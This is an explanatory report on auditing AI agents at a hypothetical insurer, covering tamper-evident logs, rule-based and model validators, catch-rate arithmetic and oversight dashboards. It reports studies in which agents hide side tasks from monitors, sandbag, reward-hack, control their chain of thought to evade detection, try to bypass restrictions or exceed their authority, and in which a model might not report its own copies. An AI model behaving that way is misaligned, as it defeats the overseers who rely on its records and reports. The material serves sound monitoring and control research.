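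The system that carries out an action should therefore record it. The payment system records payments, the mail server records emails, and the document store records which version of a policy someone opened. The document store's record would have shown that the refusal of the roof claim relied on an expired policy, whatever the agent wrote in its explanation.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describe a hypothetical firm that promises that a person approves every external email. The agent's chat window records a user's confirmation for one email, and the mail server records its delivery, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. If that server's log is complete, this one email is enough to disprove the promise, while proving it would require matching every external email with an approval. Logging laws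 may not settle whether a firm kept such a promise. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but, as Zhao and colleagues note, does not specify which records would confirm a given claim.

A second record is most useful when someone compares it with the first. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger, separate from the log, of messages between the harness and the model, programs that ran, and files that changed. Anything that appeared only in the ledger was an omission from the log, while anything that appeared only in the log was a possible fabrication. This comparison exposed all 28 falsified logs. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

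The insurer can do the same with its bank statement every night. A payment with no log entry means something acted outside the logged path, and a log entry with no payment means the order failed or the entry is false. Each payment and its log entry need a shared reference number, because two payments of €6,400 on the same morning would otherwise be hard to tell apart.

The bank's record does not show why the agent paid, so the insurer still needs the harness's entries for the parent task and inputs. Some actions also leave no second record at the insurer. If an agent uses a browser to fill in a form on a roofer's website, the only independent record may be on the roofer's server. Where that matters, the insurer should make agents work through a system it controls or forbid the task.

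### Two designs and their test results

*Auditable Agents*, first published in April 2026, divides what an audit needs into five dimensions. *Action recoverability* means that auditors can establish what happened, and *lifecycle coverage* means that they can see the context, including retries, approvals and handoffs. *Policy checkability* means that the record is sufficient to decide whether an agent broke a rule. *Responsibility attribution* requires a chain from the action back to the person who started it, and *evidence integrity* requires protecting the evidence against changes.

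Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of logs from level 0, where anyone can edit entries unnoticed, through append-only and hash-chained logs to level 3, where digital signatures let outsiders verify the entries. Even a level 3 log would not reveal an action that nobody recorded. Several of the same researchers later treated completeness as a separate condition in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

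Nian's team supported the framework with three separate tests:

- A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings. In 64% of them, a tool accepted unchecked input from a model. This is indirect evidence, because insecure software can still keep good logs.
- Aegis, a program that checks and records each tool call before it runs, blocked all 48 attacks in a test set. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.
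- A method for working without logs hides statistical signals in the text that agents write. It attributed 82–87% of the text fragments to the right agent. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, it achieved only 22–24%.

At 500 actions a day, a delay of 8.3 milliseconds per action would cost one of the insurer's agents about four seconds a day, so delay is a poor reason not to keep records. False alarms would be a bigger problem, because at the same false-alarm rate Aegis would wrongly stop or hold around 1,200 actions a day across the insurer's agents.

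All three tests used the team's own tools, and the team did not audit any deployed system from start to finish. The framework also covers only rules that a machine can check from fields in the record, such as "never pay a claim twice", which excludes rules like "treat policyholders fairly".

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a more specialised logging system. Its entries record the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran. For the overpayment, this would show whether the agent asked for the wrong amount or the payment tool changed it. Entries also include the rule check, human approval, effects, sources, software versions and a link to the parent entry, even if that entry is in another agent's log.

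By design, the recorder leaves out the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that its form varies between models, that it raises privacy concerns and that some model providers may forbid customers to log it. An investigator loses a possible clue to why the agent swapped the digits but still has the evidence of what it did.

The recorder combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that can prove an entry belongs to a batch without revealing the others. It then stores one hash per batch on a public blockchain. In tests on a log of 10,000 entries, the chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed them at the final entry because no later hash depends on that entry. Adding the Merkle tree detected those changes too, but only the hashes on the blockchain exposed a second, internally consistent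 version of the log.

The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per entry and used 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Aegis was much slower partly because it also checked rules and sent each call over a network connection. Recording hashes for the insurer's daily total of 100,000 entries, in batches of 100, would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

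The insurer may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or public log may be simpler and cheaper when the parties have agreed on whom to trust. A blockchain makes more sense for companies that have no such agreement when a dispute starts.

Structured entries also made the log easier to search. When the team looked for a particular rule check, a text search returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that entry. But the researchers planted the failures, chose the questions and compared their system with a plain text log, so investigators who already have good software should expect a smaller improvement.

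Most of the workload was synthetic, with only 38 events from real agent runs. The system is not designed to record every action, and any action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. Once an intruder controls the computer, new entries may already be false when they are recorded.

### How much to keep

At 512 bytes each, 100,000 entries a day take up about 51 megabytes, or 19 gigabytes a year. Photographs, policies and letters take up far more. If each action involved 200 kilobytes of such material, the insurer would store 20 gigabytes a day, or about 7 terabytes a year. A second record adds to this, but an insurer can still afford the storage. The ledger in the *Hearsay* test needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked, and took up 2.78 times as much in practice.

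Privacy is the harder problem. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log may contain personal data, intermediate reasoning and details of access permissions, which makes it a valuable target. The insurer's claims, medical and payment systems may each be protected separately, but a thief who steals the log could get information from all three. The log should never contain passwords or login tokens.

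The insurer can reduce this risk by keeping the contents of each action in a separate, encrypted store and putting only their hashes in the chain. The Flight Recorder gives each entry its own key, so an auditor who investigates three entries can open only those three. This works as long as the insurer controls which keys it hands over. If a court orders it to surrender the key for a whole batch, every entry in the batch becomes readable.

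Separate storage also allows deletion. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for agents that erases old contents but keeps their hashes, so the chain still passes verification. The insurer could then prove that it made a payment on 3 March but could no longer show the invoice that justified it, so it should keep the contents until the deadline for complaints has passed. Whether such deletion satisfies European data protection law is unsettled, partly because the remaining details may still identify a person.

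The insurer could also collect less in the first place:

| Method | What the insurer keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full capture | The contents of every action | Privacy, since one theft exposes every policyholder |
| Sampling | Everything about 5% of claims | Any record of the other 95% |
| Capture by risk | Full contents for risky actions and summaries of the rest | Details of mistakes that start in a seemingly safe action |

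Sampling is good for estimating error rates but bad for resolving complaints. A 5% sample would contain only two or three of the day's 50 harmful actions on average, and most policyholders who complained would find that the insurer had no record of their claim. Sampling individual actions instead of whole claims would be even worse, because the chance of keeping all five entries for the overpayment would be about one in three million.

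Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping a full history of high-risk actions and summaries of low-risk ones. This would record payments and refusals well, but might have missed the cause of the refused roof claim. Opening a policy changes nothing, so it would probably count as low-risk, and a summary such as "policy opened" would omit the policy's year, which was the detail that mattered.

A combination works better. The insurer can keep a short entry with all eight fields for every action, including the version and hash of each document. It can keep full contents only for actions that change something outside the agent and for the earlier entries those actions relied on. When an agent refuses a claim, for example, the policy it opened becomes part of the high-risk record, even though opening it looked harmless at the time. The insurer therefore has to hold all contents for a few days, until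 it knows which ones later actions relied on.

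## Checking agents with AI validators

A complete audit trail produces 100,000 entries a day, far more than the insurer's staff can read. The insurer therefore needs AI validators, which can check every entry and hold a payment or alert a steward. But harmful actions are so rare that even an accurate validator can send stewards mostly false alerts, and a second validator helps little if it misses the same harmful actions as the first.

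### Three kinds of validator

The simplest validator is a fixed rule, a few lines of ordinary software that compare fields in the record. The insurer could block any payment above the repair estimate, and any refusal that cites a policy not in force on the day of the damage. These rules would have stopped the €6,400 payment for a €4,600 repair and the wrongful refusal of the claim for the storm-damaged roof. Fixed rules run in milliseconds, give the same answer every time and are easy to inspect. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses such rules to control which websites its coding agent, Codex, can contact. Codex can reach expected sites, cannot reach forbidden ones and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

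A rule covers only what somebody anticipated, and comparing fields will not show whether a letter is misleading. A trained classifier can handle some less exact questions. It is a statistical model that has learned from labelled examples, such as past invoices known to be genuine or fraudulent. Classifiers are quick and cheap to run, and they suit narrow questions that come up often. When Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared monitoring methods on nine tasks, simple classifiers trained on examples of the task beat language models on six. But a new insurer of this kind has few confirmed harmful actions to use as examples, and a new version of the agent may fail in ways unlike any of these.

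A language model can read everything an agent did on one claim, along with the original instruction and the insurer's rules. It can judge questions that depend on context, such as whether an instruction to settle a claim also allowed the agent to contact the policyholder's neighbour for photographs. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which tests whether agents exceed their authority, reports that model judges and people agreed on 97% of authorisation judgments in a sample. They disagreed where the boundary was unclear, and the model's judgments were more permissive. Language models are also slower and more expensive than the alternatives, and both agents and outsiders can deceive them.

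Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can perform it. The insurer would therefore use fixed rules to check payment limits and policy dates, a classifier to detect invoice fraud, and a language model to judge whether a refusal letter treats the policyholder fairly.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working system that combines fixed rules with a language model to approve Claude Code's actions in place of the user. The rules let the agent read files and edit those inside the project, where a programmer can easily undo a change. The model checks everything else, including web requests and commands that could delete data. The insurer could similarly let agents read claim forms without a model's approval, although it would still need the rule about policy dates.

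### Before, during or after the action

A validator that checks an action before it runs can prevent the harm entirely, but the agent has to wait. If a language model takes three seconds per check, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would spend 25 minutes of it waiting. That may be acceptable, since the policyholder will hardly notice a few more seconds. Cost is the larger problem if the model rereads the whole run before each action. In a run of ten actions, it would read one entry, then two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 55, compared with only ten if it read the run once at the end.

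So it makes sense to reserve these checks for risky actions. OpenAI does this in Codex with Auto-review, a separate agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At the same proportions, the insurer's validator would examine 7,200 actions a day instead of 100,000, but claims work has no sandbox in which most actions are harmless.

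A check before an action only works if a rejection stops the action. Jarmak distinguishes a gate, which can change what happens next, from an advisory review, which may record a rejection while the action goes ahead. The insurer's validator is only advisory if it writes "do not pay" in a log that the payment system never reads.

A validator can instead follow a run live without making the agent wait. It reads each action too late to stop it, but it can stop the next one. This would have helped with the refused roof claim. The agent opened the expired policy several steps before it drafted the letter, so the validator would have had time to flag the problem. A validator that saw only the finished letter would have found the exclusion correctly quoted and might have missed that the policy had expired.

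Subagents complicate validation because the validator may see only part of the work. Inside a subagent's run, the parent agent's instruction looks like an order from a person. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the parent delegates the work, while the validator can still compare it with the user's request, and then checks the subagent's actions before the results go back to the parent.

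Checking after the run is cheapest and allows the most thorough comparison. A slow, expensive model can read everything once, and other software can compare the log with the bank statement. But Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the harm may already have occurred by the time anyone reviews the run.

| When the validator checks | Delay for the agent | Cost | Power to prevent harm |
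|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | The action waits for an answer | High if a language model checks everything, low for fixed rules | Can stop the action |
| During a run | Little or none | Moderate, depending on how often the validator reads the run | Can stop later actions |
| After a run | None | Lowest per run | Can only stop or reverse harm that is not yet final |

The insurer needs all three. Fixed rules can check every payment and letter before it is sent, and a language model can also check refusals and large payments. Another model can follow the riskier claims, and a nightly review can look for mistakes that the faster checks missed.

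### Why most alerts are false

Three measures describe how well a validator works. Coverage is the share of agent actions that it examines. Catch rate is the share of the harmful actions it examines that it flags. Alert precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful.

Suppose the insurer's validator examines all 100,000 daily actions, catches 80% of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

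harmful actions flagged = 50 × 80% = 40

harmless actions flagged = 99,950 × 1% ≈ 1,000

alert precision = 40 ÷ 1,040 ≈ 4%

The validator wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and there are 1,999 harmless actions for every harmful one, so a steward would open about 25 false alerts for each real one. For half the alerts to be real, the insurer would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.04% while still catching the same share of harmful actions.

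A second stage can help. Suppose another check examines only the flagged actions, keeps 90% of the true alerts and drops 95% of the false ones:

| | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Alert precision | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one stage | 40 | About 1,000 | 4% | 80% |
| After two stages | 36 | About 50 | 42% | 72% |

The number of alerts stewards must review falls from 1,040 to 86, but 14 harmful actions a day now get through instead of ten. The insurer accepts four more missed cases a day so that stewards have a chance of reading the remaining alerts properly.

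These assumptions are close to what Anthropic measured in auto mode. The fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, where the model reasons before deciding, reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms and kept about 89% of its correct flags.

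At those rates, the insurer would still get about 400 false alarms a day, along with 41 or 42 correct ones. False alarms matter less in auto mode because they usually go back to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. The agent stops and asks a person only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. The insurer could also send alarms back to the agent when it picks the wrong document, but should be more careful with payments, because an agent could keep trying different amounts until one passes, without correcting the mistake.

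Making a validator more suspicious can also increase false alarms. In a test of an automated code checker, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) added an instruction to look for problems that the visible tests did not cover. Over eight readings of each program, the checker's catch rate rose from 30% to 61%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 16% to 37%. At a 37% false-alarm rate, the insurer would get nearly 37,000 false alerts a day. OpenAI accepted a slightly lower catch rate in its code reviewer to get fewer false alarms, because people bypass a check that is slow or noisy.

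A validator can have a good published score and still raise many false alerts. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, scores monitors by multiplying the share of bad cases they catch by the share of good cases they pass. A validator that catches 80% of harmful actions and passes 99% of harmless ones scores 0.79. One that catches 89% of harmful actions and passes 89% of harmless ones gets the same score, but it would give the insurer 11,000 false alerts a day instead of 1,000. The score is useful for comparing monitors on a balanced test, but an insurer should ask for the two rates separately.

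### Measured catch rates

In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested what happens when an agent tries to hide something from its monitor. Researchers gave each agent a main task and a secret side task, such as copying a phrase into a file or installing unsafe software. They told the monitor only about the main task. The monitor read the run and estimated the probability that something was wrong, and the researchers set the alarm threshold so that 5% of innocent runs triggered it.

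Monitors caught an average of 52% of the side tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 completed successfully when they could see only its actions and visible outputs. When they could also read its chain of thought, they caught 80%. The gain was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, and perhaps because monitors already often caught its side tasks without them.

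The threshold applied to whole runs rather than single actions, which makes the number of false alerts more manageable. If an average claim takes ten actions, the insurer's 100,000 daily actions amount to about 10,000 runs, and a 5% false-alert rate would produce about 500 false alerts a day. The same rate applied to single actions would produce about 5,000.

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) covers two other kinds of bad behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, and sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can. Reading the chain of thought helped a great deal in detecting sandbagging but little in detecting reward hacking, which usually shows up in what the agent produces. Similarly, an overpayment leaves a visible trace, while an agent that quietly does a careless fraud check may leave no trace outside its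 reasoning.

Developers have also measured the validators they use in their own products. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked in a programming environment where a clearly dangerous command replaced one approval request. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harder test, whose designers placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other.

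| Validator | What it had to catch | Catch rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, as first described by Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | 83% | 0.4% of real actions |
| Auto mode in the Anthropic study with paid testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 89% | – |
| Auto mode in the test summarised by BestHub | 142 actions near the limits of what the user allowed | 19% | 19.8% |
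| Auto-review, according to Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic cases of agents going too far | 90.3% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Monitors without reasoning, tested by METR | Side tasks hidden by GPT-5 | 52% | 5% of innocent runs |
| The same monitors with reasoning | Side tasks hidden by GPT-5 | 80% | 5% of innocent runs |
| Best monitors in the METR dataset | Reward hacking and sandbagging | 80–90% | 5% |

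Auto mode's catch rate ranges from 19% to 89%, mostly because the tests differ in difficulty. The test that produced the 83% figure is the closest to normal use, but it had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that an 89% catch rate still leaves 11% of dangerous commands unblocked. Nearly all of these tests involve programming or other computer tasks, so the insurer can't use them to estimate how many wrongly refused claims its validator would catch.

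In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" some work had not necessarily agreed to delete its history. METR similarly found that monitors often detected an unrelated action but treated it as probably part of the task.

The insurer's validator could make the same mistake if it detects that a payment exceeds the estimate but assumes the claims handler approved the increase. A better prompt may not fix this. Anthropic tried several, and none solved more problems than it created. The insurer can more easily require a recorded approval for any payment above the estimate and use a fixed rule to check for it.

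### When two validators miss the same thing

Adding a second validator catches more harmful actions, but it helps less if it tends to miss the same ones as the first. Suppose two validators each miss 20% of harmful actions, and the insurer acts if either raises an alert. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same action 20% × 20% = 4% of the time, or two of the 50 harmful actions a day. But if the second validator misses 70% of the actions that got past the first, both miss 20% × 70% = 14%, or seven a day. The second validator also adds its own false alarms, up to another 1,000 a day at a rate of 1%.

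Language models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where zero would mean no relationship and one a perfect match. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

Majority voting can fail when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could tell which model to believe without already knowing the answer. An insurer could investigate every alert so that a model that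 notices a problem alone isn't outvoted, but it would then have to deal with every model's false alarms.

Some pairs of models are more likely than others to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture, and among more accurate models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found, across 700 pairs of models, that differences in how two models appear to produce their answers help predict how often they fail together. These studies used exam questions and forecasts, so they do not show how often two validators would miss the same bad payment. The 70% in the insurer's example is only an illustration, but assuming that validators make errors independently would be hard to defend.

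This makes it hard to choose between one strong validator and several different ones. The argument for using the strongest model is that better models catch more problems. In the METR experiments, more capable monitors were better at detecting hidden side tasks, though more capable agents were better at hiding them. Trębacz and colleagues also found that stronger models were better at recognising both risks and what users intended. Adding a weak model would increase variety but might mainly produce false alarms, and a second strong model may add less variety than one would expect from a different brand.

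The argument for using different models is that a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. If the same model runs the agent and the validator, both may rely on the expired policy because it appeared first in the search results. More worryingly, a model with goals of its own might deliberately not report another copy of itself. The insurer cannot rule this out by making the model more accurate, because the validator would recognize the problem and still not report it.

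The insurer should use its best model for the main check and also have a good model from another developer check some of the riskiest claims. It should measure how many harmful actions the second model finds that the first missed. Using different sources of evidence is likely to help more than using different models, because two models that read the same false log can make the same mistake. A rule that compares the log with the bank statement does not depend on either model's judgment.

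Adding a person doesn't guarantee independence either. In the Anthropic study, human testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but only six (5%) of the 116 that auto mode missed. People clicking through approval requests would therefore have added almost nothing to the automated check, though stewards with time and better evidence might add much more.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

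In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system for the coding agents that its own staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a strong language model, checked each run afterward, with access to everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

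The monitor found agents that had tried to get around restrictions or upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had found no real cases of sabotage, and that the agents seemed too eager to finish their tasks rather than to have plans of their own. To address the problem of a model monitoring itself, OpenAI's researchers also had different monitors, including older models, check the same runs. They still preferred to rely mainly on their strongest models, partly because most of the misbehaviour they saw came from this eagerness to finish tasks.

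The 99.9% figure is a coverage rate for coding work only, and it does not measure how many bad actions the monitor catches. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the cybersecurity evaluations during which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

OpenAI reported, as evidence that the monitor worked, that the monitor had flagged every problem employees reported independently, along with others they had not reported. Employees can report only what they notice, so this comparison is weak evidence, though better than none. The insurer would face the same problem if it compared its validator with customer complaints. Policyholders complain about refused claims but rarely about being paid too much, so a validator could flag every action that led to a complaint and still miss every overpayment.

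A better comparison would use harmful actions the insurer already knows about, including some that are hard to spot. The insurer could stage harmless violations, such as a payment order to a test account, and count how many the validator flags. OpenAI's researchers accepted that they needed to test the monitor against agents trying to evade it. They thought such an agent would probably reveal its plans in its chain of thought, since their models at the time seemed to have little control over its contents.

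Review within 30 minutes would still be too slow for the insurer's emails and instant transfers. OpenAI has since tightened its own monitoring. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026, describes a system that monitors all internal work in which Astra uses tools and pages people who can stop the work.

### Whether chain of thought remains useful

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning relies on the agent to write down what it is doing. In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their chain of thought, as a way to estimate whether they could disguise it. The models had limited control, and even less when they had to reason for longer. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

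Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to Forkast, a trade publication, the measure of control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

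OpenAI cautions that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in other evaluations. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That may mean Astra behaves better, but if the flags depended partly on its chain of thought, some of the reduction could instead come from reasoning that reveals less.

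Monitoring can become harder even when nobody tells the model to hide anything. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information in its standard tests too. Charnock and colleagues give two possible reasons why reading it may become less useful. Astra can complete more tasks without writing out its reasoning, leaving a monitor less to read. At Anthropic, a technical error meant that 8% of training episodes based rewards partly on the model's private reasoning. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it explains what the model does.

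New architectures could take this further by moving more of the reasoning into calculations that people cannot read. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI alarmed several safety experts by using looped Transformers, which pass information through parts of the model repeatedly, in Astra. The experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as "deeply worried" about the trend.

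Some validators would lose little without access to an agent's reasoning. The validator in Anthropic's auto mode never reads the agent's reasoning or explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to talk it into approving a bad action. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls made the validator worse at spotting actions that went too far. This is consistent with the METR experiments, where agents were deliberately hiding a second task and their private reasoning often revealed it.

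The insurer should therefore use chain of thought as additional evidence when its vendor makes it available, but never let a reassuring explanation cancel an alert about an action. Each time it changes the agent's model, it should also measure the validator's catch rate with and without the reasoning. If the gap narrows because the validator has become worse at detecting hidden problems, the insurer should restrict what agents can do without approval until other checks compensate for the lost detection.

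## Designing the auditing dashboard

The steward who approved the wrongful refusal of the roof claim could not see the policy's date on his screen. Designers should start from the decisions people will make with the dashboard. A steward decides whether a payment may go ahead, and a manager decides whether to keep using the agent that ordered it. The insurer can leave out any number that could not change a decision, even if its software already collects it.

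### Three readers and their screens

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which someone monitors a system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then observes the effect. The paper argues that this loop has to run in at least three layers.

In real-time oversight, a person halts or corrects a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a person monitors many cases and changes the system itself. For example, a designer may notice that a model is becoming less accurate and retrain it. In compliance oversight, a person enforces laws and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to demand retraining.

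One person at a small insurer could fill two of these roles, but each role still needs its own screen. This is because a steward with ten minutes to stop a payment does not need monthly trends, and a claims manager will not find those trends by opening claims one at a time.

| Reader at the insurer | Decision | What the screen shows | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steward, watching cases live | Whether this action should go ahead | The action, the rule it may break, the source documents with their dates, and the time left to stop it | Approve, reject or reverse the action, stop the agent, or refer the case |
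| Claims manager and the validator's owner, watching overall behaviour | Whether the agents and their checks still work well enough | Catch rate, alert precision, review times and overrides, for each type of action and each version of the agent | Restrict or withdraw an agent, return to an older version, or change a validator's rule |
| Compliance officer | Whether the insurer is keeping to its rules, contracts and the law | Agents without an owner, permission changes, missing approvals and gaps in the audit trail | Suspend an agent, demand a correction or report a breach |

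For the roof claim, the steward's screen would show the coverage dates of the policy the agent opened next to the date of the damage. It would sort alerts by the time left to stop each action, so a payment scheduled for five o'clock today would appear above a letter the mail server is holding until tomorrow. The agent's explanation should come last, because a fluent one might persuade the steward before he has looked at the documents.

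Gaube and colleagues set three conditions for successful monitoring: the right information has to be available, the person has to notice it, and they have to interpret it correctly. The original screen failed the first condition. A policy date in small grey type would fail the second, and a steward who did not know that the exclusion had changed between policies could fail the third.

This structure is a proposal that Gaube and colleagues tried out on paper in four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They did not measure whether the structure prevents harm. They also concede that live oversight may not be feasible when many agents interact, which makes the second screen more important for an insurer with 200 agents.

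### Eight measures and what they should trigger

Each measure on the second and third screens needs a formula and an action to take when the number is bad. The thresholds below are invented, and an insurer would have to set its own.

| Measure | Formula | Action it should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Actions the validator examined ÷ all actions in an independent count | If any payment or letter escaped the validator, close that route until someone explains why |
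| Catch rate on seeded tests | Staged violations flagged ÷ staged violations examined | Below 75% for a type of action, require a person's approval for that type |
| Alert precision | Flagged actions that were harmful ÷ all flagged actions | Below 20% for a week, change the validator's rule or add a second check |
| Time to review | Time of the steward's decision − time of the action, as a median and for the slowest 5% | If the slowest 5% take longer than the time available to cancel, hold such actions until a steward decides |
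| Backlog | Flagged actions still waiting for a decision | If stewards cannot clear it before the next payment run, postpone the run |
| Steward override rate | Actions that stewards rejected, changed or reversed ÷ actions they reviewed | After a sudden rise, check the agent's latest version; after a sudden fall, give the stewards more seeded tests |
| Permission changes | Changes to what agents may do, and how many lack a recorded approval | After any unapproved change, restore the old permission and investigate |
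| Agents without an owner | Agents in the login records that have no current owner in the register | Suspend each one until someone takes responsibility for it |

Seeded tests are harmless violations that the insurer stages. If one never reaches the validator, it lowers coverage but not the catch rate, because the validator had no chance to flag it. The software also has to exclude these tests when it calculates alert precision. Suppose the insurer's validators raise 100 alerts a day, 40 of them about harmful actions, so precision is 40%. If the software also counted 40 flagged tests as harmful actions, it would show 80 out of 140, or 57%.

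The dashboard should show both the median time to review and the time taken by the slowest reviews, because the median can be low even when a few decisions are very slow. If the median is 12 minutes but the slowest five of the day's 100 alerts take over three hours, some of those five may concern payments that have already gone out. Both figures should include each waiting alert at its current age, since counting only completed reviews would leave out an alert that nobody has opened since the morning.

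At ten minutes per alert, two stewards who each work a ten-hour day can review 120 alerts a day. They can keep up with 100 alerts a day, but if a new version of the agent doubles that number, the backlog will grow by 80 alerts a day.

The override rate would equal alert precision if stewards were always right, so the insurer can use a gap between the two to detect stewards' mistakes, provided that a second person judges which alerts were real. Suppose this person re-examines 100 alerts and finds 40 harmful actions, but the stewards had overridden only 12. The stewards let at least 28 harmful actions through, and the manager would never find out if the software assumed every steward's decision was correct.

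To count agents without an owner, the insurer has to start from the login records, because an agent that nobody registered will not appear in a count based on the register.

### How certain a catch rate is

If the validator flags 40 of 50 seeded tests, the catch rate is 80%, but another 50 tests might give a different result. The dashboard should therefore show a range. A common choice is the Wilson interval:

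[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of tests caught, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the formula gives 77.9% plus or minus 10.9 percentage points, or about 67% to 89%. If the insurer repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true catch rate for tests of this kind.

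More tests narrow the interval. Catching 400 of 500 violations gives an interval of about 76% to 83%. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, since catching 50 of 50 gives 93% to 100%, and at the lower end the validator would miss one violation in 14.

Suppose the validator catches 36 of the next 50 tests. The catch rate has fallen from 80% to 72%, but the new interval runs from 58% to 83%, so the fall may be due to chance. The insurer should require approvals anyway while it runs more tests, because unnecessary approvals take some staff time, while a validator that has deteriorated could do policyholders much more harm. The insurer should require stronger evidence before it gives agents more freedom. It should wait until the lower end of the interval is above 75%, a standard that the original result of 40 out of 50 would not meet.

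The catch rate also lets the insurer estimate how much harm it is missing:

estimated harmful actions = confirmed harmful actions flagged ÷ catch rate

If 40 violations are confirmed in a day and the validator catches 80% of them, the estimated total is 50, so the validator missed about ten. Using the ends of the interval for the catch rate gives a total of 45 to 60, with 5 to 20 missed. This assumes that the validator examines every action and that staged violations are as hard to spot as real ones. Real ones are probably harder to spot, because people write tests for the kinds of harm they already know, so the true number missed may be higher.

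### Two existing dashboards

GitLab, which sells a software development platform, offers an AI Governance Dashboard in beta. Three tiles at the top count agents, sessions and tool calls for the last week or 30 days, and show how each total compares with the previous period. Below them, a manager can compare the agents in use with the approved ones and see which projects have the most agent activity.

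A reviewer of GitLab's own agents can open a session to see the developer's prompt, the model, the tools the agent called and the project it changed, and can download a copy as evidence. GitLab claims that the product, which it is still testing, records every agent action in one audit trail and that nobody can alter the downloaded copy.

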